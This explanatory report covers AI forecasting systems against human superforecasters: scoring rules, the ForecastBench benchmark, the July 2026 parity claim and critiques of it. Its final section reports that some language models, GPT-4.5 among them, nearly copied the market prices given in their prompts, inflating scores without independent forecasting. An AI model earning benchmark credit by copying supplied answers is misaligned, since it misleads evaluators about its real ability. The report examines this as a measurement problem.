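# AI forecasters and the best human forecasters: how close they are and how anyone knows

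## The August 2026 claim and how forecasts are scored

Psychologists and intelligence agencies use "forecasting" to mean putting a numerical probability on a future event, such as an election result, a ceasefire or a central bank's next decision, and scoring it once the outcome is known. Until recently, people rather than statistical models made nearly all forecasts on political questions, because such questions rarely come with the tidy data those models need. An AI forecaster uses a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to research a question about the future and estimate a probability. Several companies now build these systems, and since 2024 researchers and contest organisers have been trying to measure how their accuracy compares with that of the best human forecasters.

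On 22 August 2026, Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters. He is one of Good Judgment's superforecasters, the name the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave to the most accurate people in a series of forecasting tournaments. He also has a stake in AI forecasting, since he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose results he cites as evidence.

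De Neufville's answer used to be different. In October 2024 he asked in a post whether AI could compete with human forecasters and concluded that it apparently could not yet. In July 2025 he wrote that even the strongest LLMs were no match for the top people on questions about politics and society. Other people's measurements from that year support his view. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities on public questions. The models appeared to score better than the site's crowd but significantly worse than a group that Lu calls superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported an error score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters,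 where lower is better.

De Neufville changed his mind because of contest results and AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group of which Tetlock is president, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark, meaning that the difference had become too small to detect. Preseen's system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in the summer cup when de Neufville wrote. He had also doubted that LLMs could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge, until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. The mathematics is weaker evidence than the contest results, because a proof can be checked as it is being built, while a forecaster has to act on partial evidence and wait weeks or years for the outcome. Skill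 at one need not carry over to the other.

De Neufville does not rely heavily on the tournament standings either, calling them "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". His own example supports this caution. The Preseen bot came third in the spring contest, but in July, while the summer contest was still running, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, put it at about fortieth.

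### Speed and base rates in place of judgement

In his essay, de Neufville also argues that machines might be good at forecasting because judgement matters less than he once supposed. He thinks people often use it as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. The usual case against LLMs is that they have never lived in the world and so lack a tacit sense of how things tend to go, and he grants that their judgement is generally worse than a person's.

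The analysis he has in mind begins with base rates, which are how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Alexander illustrates the method in a review of Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The example is the chance of a war between the two Koreas in the next ten years. A poor forecaster goes by a feeling about North Korea and says 90%, or by a feeling about modern wars and says 10%. A good one notes that the Koreas have gone about fifty years without a war, which suggests no more than about 20% per decade, and then adjusts for present circumstances, perhaps lowering the estimate to 15% because North Korea has fewer allies than it once had.

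A person grounds one or two parts of a forecast in historical frequencies and fills in the rest by feel. De Neufville says an LLM can ground almost every part in explicit historical frequencies and detailed analysis. He reckons that in half an hour it does research that would take him a week. Preseen's system has used sources that few human entrants would check. For one Metaculus Cup question it read election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board, written in Amharic, which very few entrants can read. For another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

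A well-known weakness of base rates in politics is that somebody has to decide which events count as the same kind. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, including Tetlock, called geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly" domain for this reason in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023). An analyst predicting the spillover from Syria's civil war can only compare it with earlier civil wars, which are few and differ from one another more than psychiatric patients with the same diagnosis do. The researchers doubted that people would soon hand control of such forecasts to algorithms, and thought that people should not.

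The algorithms they had in mind were mostly statistical models, which need numbers in columns. An LLM can read the history of every one of those wars, which removes part of the difficulty but doesn't settle which wars resemble Syria's. De Neufville's argument therefore shows that forecasting requires less judgement than people assumed, but leaves open how much accuracy still depends on the judgement that remains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly notes that LLMs may have an advantage on questions taken directly from data series, where most of the work is looking up figures and establishing base rates. The institute considers prediction-market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways.

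De Neufville notes that the systems cannot always open web pages that a person can, particularly pages that use JavaScript. He expects their accuracy to rise when developers fix this, and infers that they are not near the limit of their accuracy. More seriously, the systems sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or miss connections that another forecaster would make. He replies that people make all of these mistakes too, which is true but doesn't show who makes them more often.

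De Neufville ends by arguing that a bare probability is of little help to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. Convening a human panel to work through every alternative is slow and expensive, but a machine can keep answering follow-up questions. He thinks this could make forecasting a tool for everyone, and that the remaining question is how much human supervision the systems still need.

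### How Tetlock found the superforecasters

The human standard comes from Tetlock's research on expert predictions. In 1984 he watched American liberals and conservatives argue over the future of the Soviet Union. Neither camp foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, yet both explained them easily afterwards. He started collecting predictions from experts that he could later check, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that events to which the experts gave an 85% probability happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time. On some kinds of question, the experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation or chance, represented by the dart-throwing chimpanzee that became the book's emblem.

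In the second phase, from 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded and ran forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe their own entry, the Good Judgment Project, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The project gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events and won every year by a wide margin. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together.

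The superforecasters' scores did not drift back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the top 2% had merely been lucky. Slate Star Codex's review of Tetlock's book gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and reports that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title in the second. The review also notes that Tetlock chose the 2% cut-off. Nobody found a gap in ability between the people just above it and the people just below.

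Selection was also only one source of the project's accuracy. The abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". According to the 2023 paper, short online training in considering several reference classes and watching for overconfidence improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. Forecasters who worked in teams beat those who worked alone. The project's statisticians combined the individual forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and then often moved the result further from 50%. To explain this adjustment, Tetlock gives the example of five advisers who each say 70% based on different information. Together they know more than any one of them, so the statisticians would raise the forecast to about 85%. Forecasts from teams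 of superforecasters didn't need this adjustment, because the members had already shared what they knew.

"The best people" can mean one gifted forecaster, a team that settles on a forecast through debate, or the median of a group who never meet. A crowd's median usually beats most of the individuals in it, and a system that matches a typical superforecaster may still do worse than a well-run team of them. Metaculus also has its own paid Pro Forecasters, whom it chose for their strong records on its site and who are a different group from Tetlock's superforecasters.

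In the same conversation, which took place before John Bolton left his post as US national security adviser, Tetlock said that algorithms easily beat people at chess or at screening loan applicants but were not very helpful on whether America would be at war with Iran the next week. He suspected that this would not always be true.

### From question to probability

An AI forecaster usually starts as an ordinary commercial model. The developer then writes a scaffold, a program that directs the model's searches, prompts, repeated runs and final adjustment. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's newsletter survey of these systems, finds the same parts in most of them. The system retrieves news and data, the model reasons about them, and the scaffold combines several such attempts into one number. A last step corrects for known tendencies, such as forecasting too close to 50%. An AI forecaster that enters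 a tournament and submits its forecasts without human help is called a bot.

Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch, which gave him access so that he could write about it. He had read about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its explanation broke the event into steps that would all have to succeed and listed the obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable leaves little slack before 2040, people might not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and the United States does not routinely count colds.

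Preseen's system gave 8.8% to the same question, and a human superforecaster whom Alexander consulted said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters could all be wrong, and nobody will be able to score the answer before 2040.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A forecast is scored after its question resolves as yes or no under published criteria. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

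Mellers and Tetlock's 2019 chapter scores a forecast on whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster gives a 40% chance that he falls and a 60% chance that he stays. Assad stayed, so the Brier score is (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. Had he fallen, it would have been (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. The chapter's formula adds a squared term for each of the two outcomes, which would give 0.32 and 0.72, but the results it prints are the one-term values. Both conventions are in use, and the two-term score is twice the one-term score, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* notes. Anyone who compares Brier scores from different papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

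The logarithmic score takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The Assad forecast earns ln 0.60 = −0.51 if he stays and ln 0.40 = −0.92 if he falls. Here higher is better, and 0 is perfect. On moderate forecasts the two rules behave much alike. They part company near certainty:

| Probability given to the event | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
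|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% changes the Brier score very little, even when the forecaster is wrong. The same change lowers the logarithmic score by 2.3 points when the forecaster is wrong and raises it by 0.009 when the forecaster is right. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens would score minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants to reward accuracy about rare and consequential events, those with chances under 10% or over 90%.

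### Why honesty is the best strategy

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that an obvious alternative, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, is not proper. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 over the six faces, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. An answer of 0% gets the highest average, even though the forecaster knows a six is possible.

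The Brier score removes the temptation, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability p, and let q be the number reported. With chance p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With chance 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², because the two terms in pq² cancel. Completing the square gives

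E(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part, (q − p)², depends on the report. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 80% and reports it has an expected score of 0.16. Reporting 90% instead raises that to 0.17, and reporting 99% raises it to about 0.196. Honest reporting is also best under the logarithmic score, because the derivative of its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

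A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong. One way to check is to measure calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Tetlock's experts were badly calibrated, because events they gave an 85% chance happened only 65% or 70% of the time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, are well calibrated.

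A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Skill lies in moving away from the average in the right direction, and this improves both Brier and logarithmic scores, as does better calibration.

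### Why a raw score means little

The term p(1 − p) stays in the expected score however good the forecaster is. Someone who knows the true chance of every event exactly will still average 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0196 on events with a 2% chance.

A forecaster who answers only the 50% questions and gets every probability right has an expected score of 0.25. One who answers only the 2% questions and says 10% each time, five times too high, has an expected score of 0.0064 + 0.0196 = 0.026, which is nearly ten times better. Hit rates have the same defect. Alexander's example is a forecaster who gets 100% of questions right when every question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A Brier score of 0.10 could be very poor or excellent, depending on the questions.

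The cleanest remedy is to have everyone answer the same questions at the same time and compare only the differences in their scores. Metaculus does this with its peer score, which takes a forecaster's logarithmic score, subtracts the average logarithmic score of everyone else on the question, and multiplies the result by 100. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their logarithmic scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, and their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's logarithmic score, but the peer score counts only the differences between forecasters.

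However, a peer score depends on who the other forecasters are. The person who said 60% gains 6 points in this example but would have lost points against two rivals who both said 80%. Scoring +20 against casual visitors is a different achievement from scoring +20 against professionals, so peer scores from different contests can't be compared directly.

Tournament totals also depend on how many questions an entrant answers and how early. Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. It averages each score over the time the question was open, with zero for the time before the first forecast. (Some contests instead use a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one fixed moment.) An entrant who averages +10 on fifty questions finishes with 500 points, while one who averages +15 but answers only twenty finishes with 300. It is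 reasonable to reward diligence, but a bot can answer every question within minutes of its opening, so some of its score may reflect promptness rather than foresight. This is one concrete reason to treat the standings as de Neufville does.

Sometimes human forecasters and AI systems have answered different questions, so comparing them requires an estimate of how hard each set was. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that it is easy to forecast whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, but not whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. He raises the point about the July parity result, which compares superforecasters' answers from 2024 with AI systems' answers to newer questions.

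## ForecastBench: AI systems against superforecasters' 2024 forecasts

The July 2026 parity result comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. Many AI benchmarks use questions with known answers, which can end up in a model's training data. The institute avoids this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and reports the first comparison between language models, superforecasters and the general public. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts only once, over nine days in July 2024, so every later comparison of AI systems with superforecasters on this benchmark depends on those forecasts.

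### How a round works

Each night a program adds new questions to a bank from nine sources. Five are data series: Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, which records political violence and protests around the world. The program uses templates to turn these into dataset questions. A round in September 2025 included whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average. The other four sources are Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people trade on questions or post probabilities for them. The program copies market questions from these sites, favouring the most active ones. The same round included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would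 report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

Every two weeks the institute draws a set of questions from the bank. The first sets had 1,000 questions; by October 2025 a set had 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. AI teams receive the set 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time for people to answer it by hand. As questions resolve, the institute averages the scores for each type and weights the two averages equally.

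The institute keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for ordinary models with a simple prompt and no tools. Teams on the tournament leaderboard may use anything they like, including web search, extra training and several models at once. The parity claim is about the tournament leaderboard. New systems are added to either leaderboard only after 50 days, because the institute found it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably.

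A third, preliminary leaderboard gives earlier results. It includes a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and leaves out market questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on this board. By mid-April three of them had fallen back below, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasters, but it is right that early rankings can change. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, three of them from one developer, Torchcast. The institute's own analysis suggests that such early results mostly hold up. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 entries than for four, but the preliminary board still covers only dataset questions, the half of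 the test that suits AI systems best.

### The forecasts of July 2024

For the human comparison, Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from the AI systems' set. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each person an hour to answer 20 questions. The 39 superforecasters had nine days, and each began by answering 20 random questions alone. About halfway through, the researchers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions, and answer more if they wished. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, and never fewer than three. The researchers used the median of each group's answers as its forecast.

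They tested 17 language models with several kinds of prompt. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best model) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

Claude was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions, even though its prompt included the market's forecast. The best model without the market forecast scored 0.136 overall. Giving the models recent news articles didn't improve their scores. The superforecasters' lead over Claude was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), although Claude was more accurate than they were on 31% of the questions.

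These results cover forecasts up to 180 days ahead, because no forecasts further ahead had resolved. Many market questions were also still open, so the researchers scored forecasts on them against the latest crowd forecast on the site. Until the questions resolve, this method rewards forecasters for agreeing with the crowd.

The models did worst on questions about two events at once, such as whether the US stock market will reach a record high and the country will also enter a recession. Half of the original AI set consisted of such pairs. The superforecasters had forecast only the single events, so the researchers multiplied those probabilities as though the events were independent. This should understate how well people would do, because someone considering both events together can account for the link between them. Even so, the superforecasters' calculated forecasts did better, scoring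 0.076 against 0.130 for GPT-4o, the best model on this measure.

### Comparing answers to different questions

In 2024 everyone answered the same 200 questions, so it was fair to compare Brier scores directly. That is no longer possible for newer models such as GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 and has no questions in common with the superforecasters. The institute therefore estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts every score accordingly.

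For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a statistical model with "two-way fixed effects", which treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster, a part due to the question, and chance. Older AI models that answered both early and late questions make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two sets. Suppose superforecasters score 0.12 on the 2024 questions and an older AI model scores 0.15. A year later, the older model scores 0.20 on a new set, while a newer model scores 0.16. The older model's score has risen by 0.05, so the new questions look 0.05 harder. The newer model would then have scored about 0.11 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters.

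This works only if the older model was equally good in both years. If outdated knowledge alone had worsened its score by 0.02, the new questions would be only 0.03 harder, the newer model's equivalent score would be 0.13, and the superforecasters would be ahead. To deal with this, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff (the date at which its training data ends). As a result, comparing 2024 with 2026 requires a chain of several models, and an error at any step carries over to the next.

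Market questions need no such chain on the tournament leaderboard. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the institute's code and data, works through the calculation. The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market stood at 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04. Subtracting the difficulty gives an adjusted score of −0.05, and the negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

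On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. The overall ranking gives those 57 questions as much weight as the superforecasters' 521 resolved forecasts on dataset questions.

The institute has reasonable evidence that the adjustment works. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, against 0.64 for rankings by unadjusted Brier score. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had been lucky in their market questions. Forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is close to 50%, so a set with many such questions could make a forecaster look better than they are. Correcting for the mix changed the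 superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible improvement. The check doesn't cover the dataset questions, where the chain of models is the larger worry.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a different number, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced because few people can tell what a Brier score of 0.086 means. The formula is

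Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. The superforecasters' Brier score at the time was 0.086, and its square root is about 0.293, which gives an index of about 70.7 (70.6 as published, from the unrounded score). The best AI systems had a Brier score of 0.103 and an index of 67.9. A forecaster would also score 70.6 by giving a probability of 70.6% to everything that went on to happen and 29.4% to everything that didn't. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right, since someone who put 51% on the correct side of every question would score only 51.

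The post also stated that the index, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that the index isn't. On a single question, the index is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, times 100, the same rule that rewards a forecaster for saying a fair die can't land on six. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. The error doesn't affect the ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them, and a lower Brier score always gives a higher index.

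The index could also easily mislead someone who follows the leaderboard over time. Before converting an adjusted market score to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which changes as more questions resolve. Dominus's figures imply that this average was about 0.0562 in April 2026, which gave the superforecasters 0.0562 − 0.0173 = 0.0389, or an index of 80.3 on market questions. By August the average had risen to 0.0769, which gave them 0.0596 and an index of 75.6, even though they had made no new forecasts. Differences between two forecasters on the same day are still meaningful, although they shrink a little as the average rises.

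### Projected dates of parity

In 2024, Karger and colleagues made a first attempt to estimate when models would match the superforecasters. They plotted the models' scores against the computing power used to train them and extended the line. The line reached the superforecasters' score at 6.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, but the top of the 95% interval was nearly 900 times the bottom, so the estimate was of very little use for predicting when that would happen.

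From October 2025 the institute extended a straight line through the best models' scores over time instead:

| Published | Superforecasters' lead | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 Brier points | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 Brier points | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 2.7 index points | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

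The January figures came after the institute had opened the benchmark to outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that two outside systems tied for second place and that the remaining gap equalled about a year of progress. For one, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok model a search tool and a programming tool, ran it eight times on each question and averaged the results. For the other, the forecasting company Cassi AI used a more elaborate process in which models generated sub-questions, searched for news and combined forecasts from two models.

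The move to May 2027 was partly due to the change of scale. On the old Brier scale, the projection made in March would have been March 2027. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, and the institute had no strong reason to think progress was closer to linear on one scale than on the other. The intervals are also too narrow to plan around, because they allow for uncertainty in fitting a line to a few models over about two years, but not for the possibility that progress stops following a line.

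The institute's separate projections for the two types of question were more accurate. In January it expected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and in August on market questions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and one moved ahead of them on market questions on 29 June. The date for overall parity was later than both, probably because a single system has to do well on both types and different models were best at each.

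### The July 2026 announcement

On 16 July the institute announced that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour about one time in seven. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis of equality only when the p-value is below 0.05.

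Finding no statistically significant difference does not establish that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a small sample of questions can hide a real difference. The superforecasters' adjusted market score has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, or about 0.017 on either side of the middle, so a real gap of that size in market accuracy could easily go undetected. In January, the institute had described a gap of that size as a year of AI progress.

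This weakness was smaller in the 2024 comparison. The superforecasters' interval (0.076 to 0.116) overlapped with Claude's (0.099 to 0.146), but the researchers could still detect the difference with great confidence because both had answered the same questions, and a hard question worsened both their scores. By 2026 there were no shared questions, and the difficulty adjustment only partly makes up for that. Some of the change from "significantly worse" to "indistinguishable" may therefore reflect a less sensitive test, although the AI systems' scores have clearly improved too.

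To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, statisticians choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 0.005 Brier points. They then need enough questions to show that the true difference is very probably smaller. ForecastBench has far too few human forecasts for that. The Forecasting Research Institute was fairly careful on this point, writing that the systems had "likely" reached parity, that many of the intervals overlapped substantially, and that results could shift as more questions resolved.

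The announcement also reported that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Its lead was 0.0047 in adjusted Brier points, and the 95% interval for its score is about seven times as wide as that lead. This is good evidence that the system is close to the superforecasters on these questions, but very weak evidence that it is better.

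### What superforecasters and experts expected

The institute had asked about this milestone a few months earlier, in a wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel published in February 2026. The panel is a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

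The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputed this summary. According to the company, the post left out a passage from the full report about how much respondents disagreed over what the milestone would mean. Some had given an early date because they thought the benchmark favoured AI, citing its old human forecasts and many questions about weather, sport and finance. One respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

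The institute correctly reported that the superforecasters gave the earliest date. But their forecast was about a benchmark rather than forecasting in general, and the word "bullish" conflates the two. The remark about repeated evaluations also deserves more attention. By August the institute had tested more than 500 entries, and the top entry in a list that long usually owes part of its position to luck.

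Another superforecaster in the survey thought the last stretch would be "brutally hard", because it would take excellent calibration and the restraint to avoid unjustified confidence. AI systems then reached parity within five months of the survey, faster than that comment suggested. The panel's question was about beating the superforecasters, so parity doesn't strictly settle it, but it makes 2030 and 2033 look much too late.

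### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied to the July announcement a week later with *Not So Fast*, which argues that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who stopped forecasting two years ago. The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and written that the comparison "grows less reliable over time".

The age of the forecasts matters mainly for statistical reasons. The superforecasters used information available in July 2024 to predict later events, and nothing suggests that people have become much better at this since, except perhaps by using AI, a possibility Bastani and colleagues allowed for in October 2025. But AI developers have now had two years to study the test's data sources and templates, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time. Good Judgment calls this an open-book exam for the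 AI teams, and the institute's plan to update the dataset questions should help.

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Its April post overstated this by saying they did not work in teams. For roughly half of the nine days, they could read one another's reasoning and discuss the questions. By contrast, a basic Good Judgment project puts at least 16 superforecasters on each question, assigns people to challenge the group's reasoning, and allows time to revise forecasts as news arrives. Since teams outperformed individuals in Tetlock's tournaments, a full team would probably have beaten the 2024 median, though nobody knows by how much on questions like these.

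A reader of the October post by Bastani and colleagues made the opposite objection, that the comparison understates the models' skill. The institute was comparing one model's forecast with the median of a group, so a model that equals the median may already be better than a typical superforecaster. This objection applies less to the current leaders, Cassi and xAI, because they also combine several forecasts into one. Taken together, the two objections imply that the human standard is higher than a single superforecaster's performance but lower than a well-organised team's.

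The third objection concerns the questions, and it is the hardest for the institute to answer with better statistics. Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month when meteorologists have models for it, and argues that many market questions are no better. Two examples from the institute's footnotes are whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and often want a range of outcomes instead of a yes or no.

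The institute emphasized the result on market questions for a similar reason. The mix of questions limits how far that result extends, but it doesn't show that AI would do worse on the questions Good Judgment has in mind. The company, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, says it hasn't found AI equal to them in its client work, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small.

Good Judgment cited two outside comparisons in its support: a test on Federal Reserve decisions, and Metaculus's finding that its Pro Forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. The Metaculus finding is now out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. Good Judgment also objected that entrants can see market prices and may simply be copying them.

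### The latest scores and the new human round

In a column published in October, Harford put the superforecasters at 68.9 on the index and the best specialised AI system at 68.8, a difference that is not statistically significant. The general public scored 62.8, and ordinary models without special tuning scored just over 61. A year earlier, Bastani and colleagues had reported that several models were ahead of the public, but that ranking came from the tournament leaderboard, where models are given market prices. Harford's figure for ordinary models probably comes from the baseline leaderboard, which doesn't provide them.

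The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, along with the updated dataset questions and a new type of question that forecasters answer with a range of values. Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. Alexander (2026) published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November after talking with people at the institute, but still relied on the July announcement. He wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, a stronger claim than any the institute had made from ForecastBench overall. The institute does not appear to have released results from the new round by early December.

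Once the new human forecasts are available, people and current AI systems will have answered the same questions again, so comparing them will no longer require the long chain of difficulty estimates. The comparison should also regain some of the precision it had in 2024. Good Judgment expects the new round to "merely reset the clock" if the superforecasters work under the same conditions as before. It has proposed an ongoing competition instead. Decision-makers would choose the questions, people and AI systems would revise their forecasts as events unfold, and anyone could follow the scores on a public dashboard.

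## Market prices shown to forecasters on ForecastBench

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a recent forecast from the website that supplied the question. On Polymarket this is a trading price, and on Metaculus, which has no trading, it is a summary of users' probabilities. Analysts of the benchmark call both a price. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that several language models were simply copying this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

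Prediction markets are fairly accurate, so a forecaster can score well by copying their prices. A forecaster who studies a question for a week and concludes that the market's 30% is right gets the same score as one who copies the 30% without reading the question. Good Judgment's complaint that the top systems may be copying prices therefore applies most directly to Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute had emphasised in July 2026.

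The prices are public, so the institute could not keep them secret. An AI team's program can easily look up the latest price of every question before the deadline.

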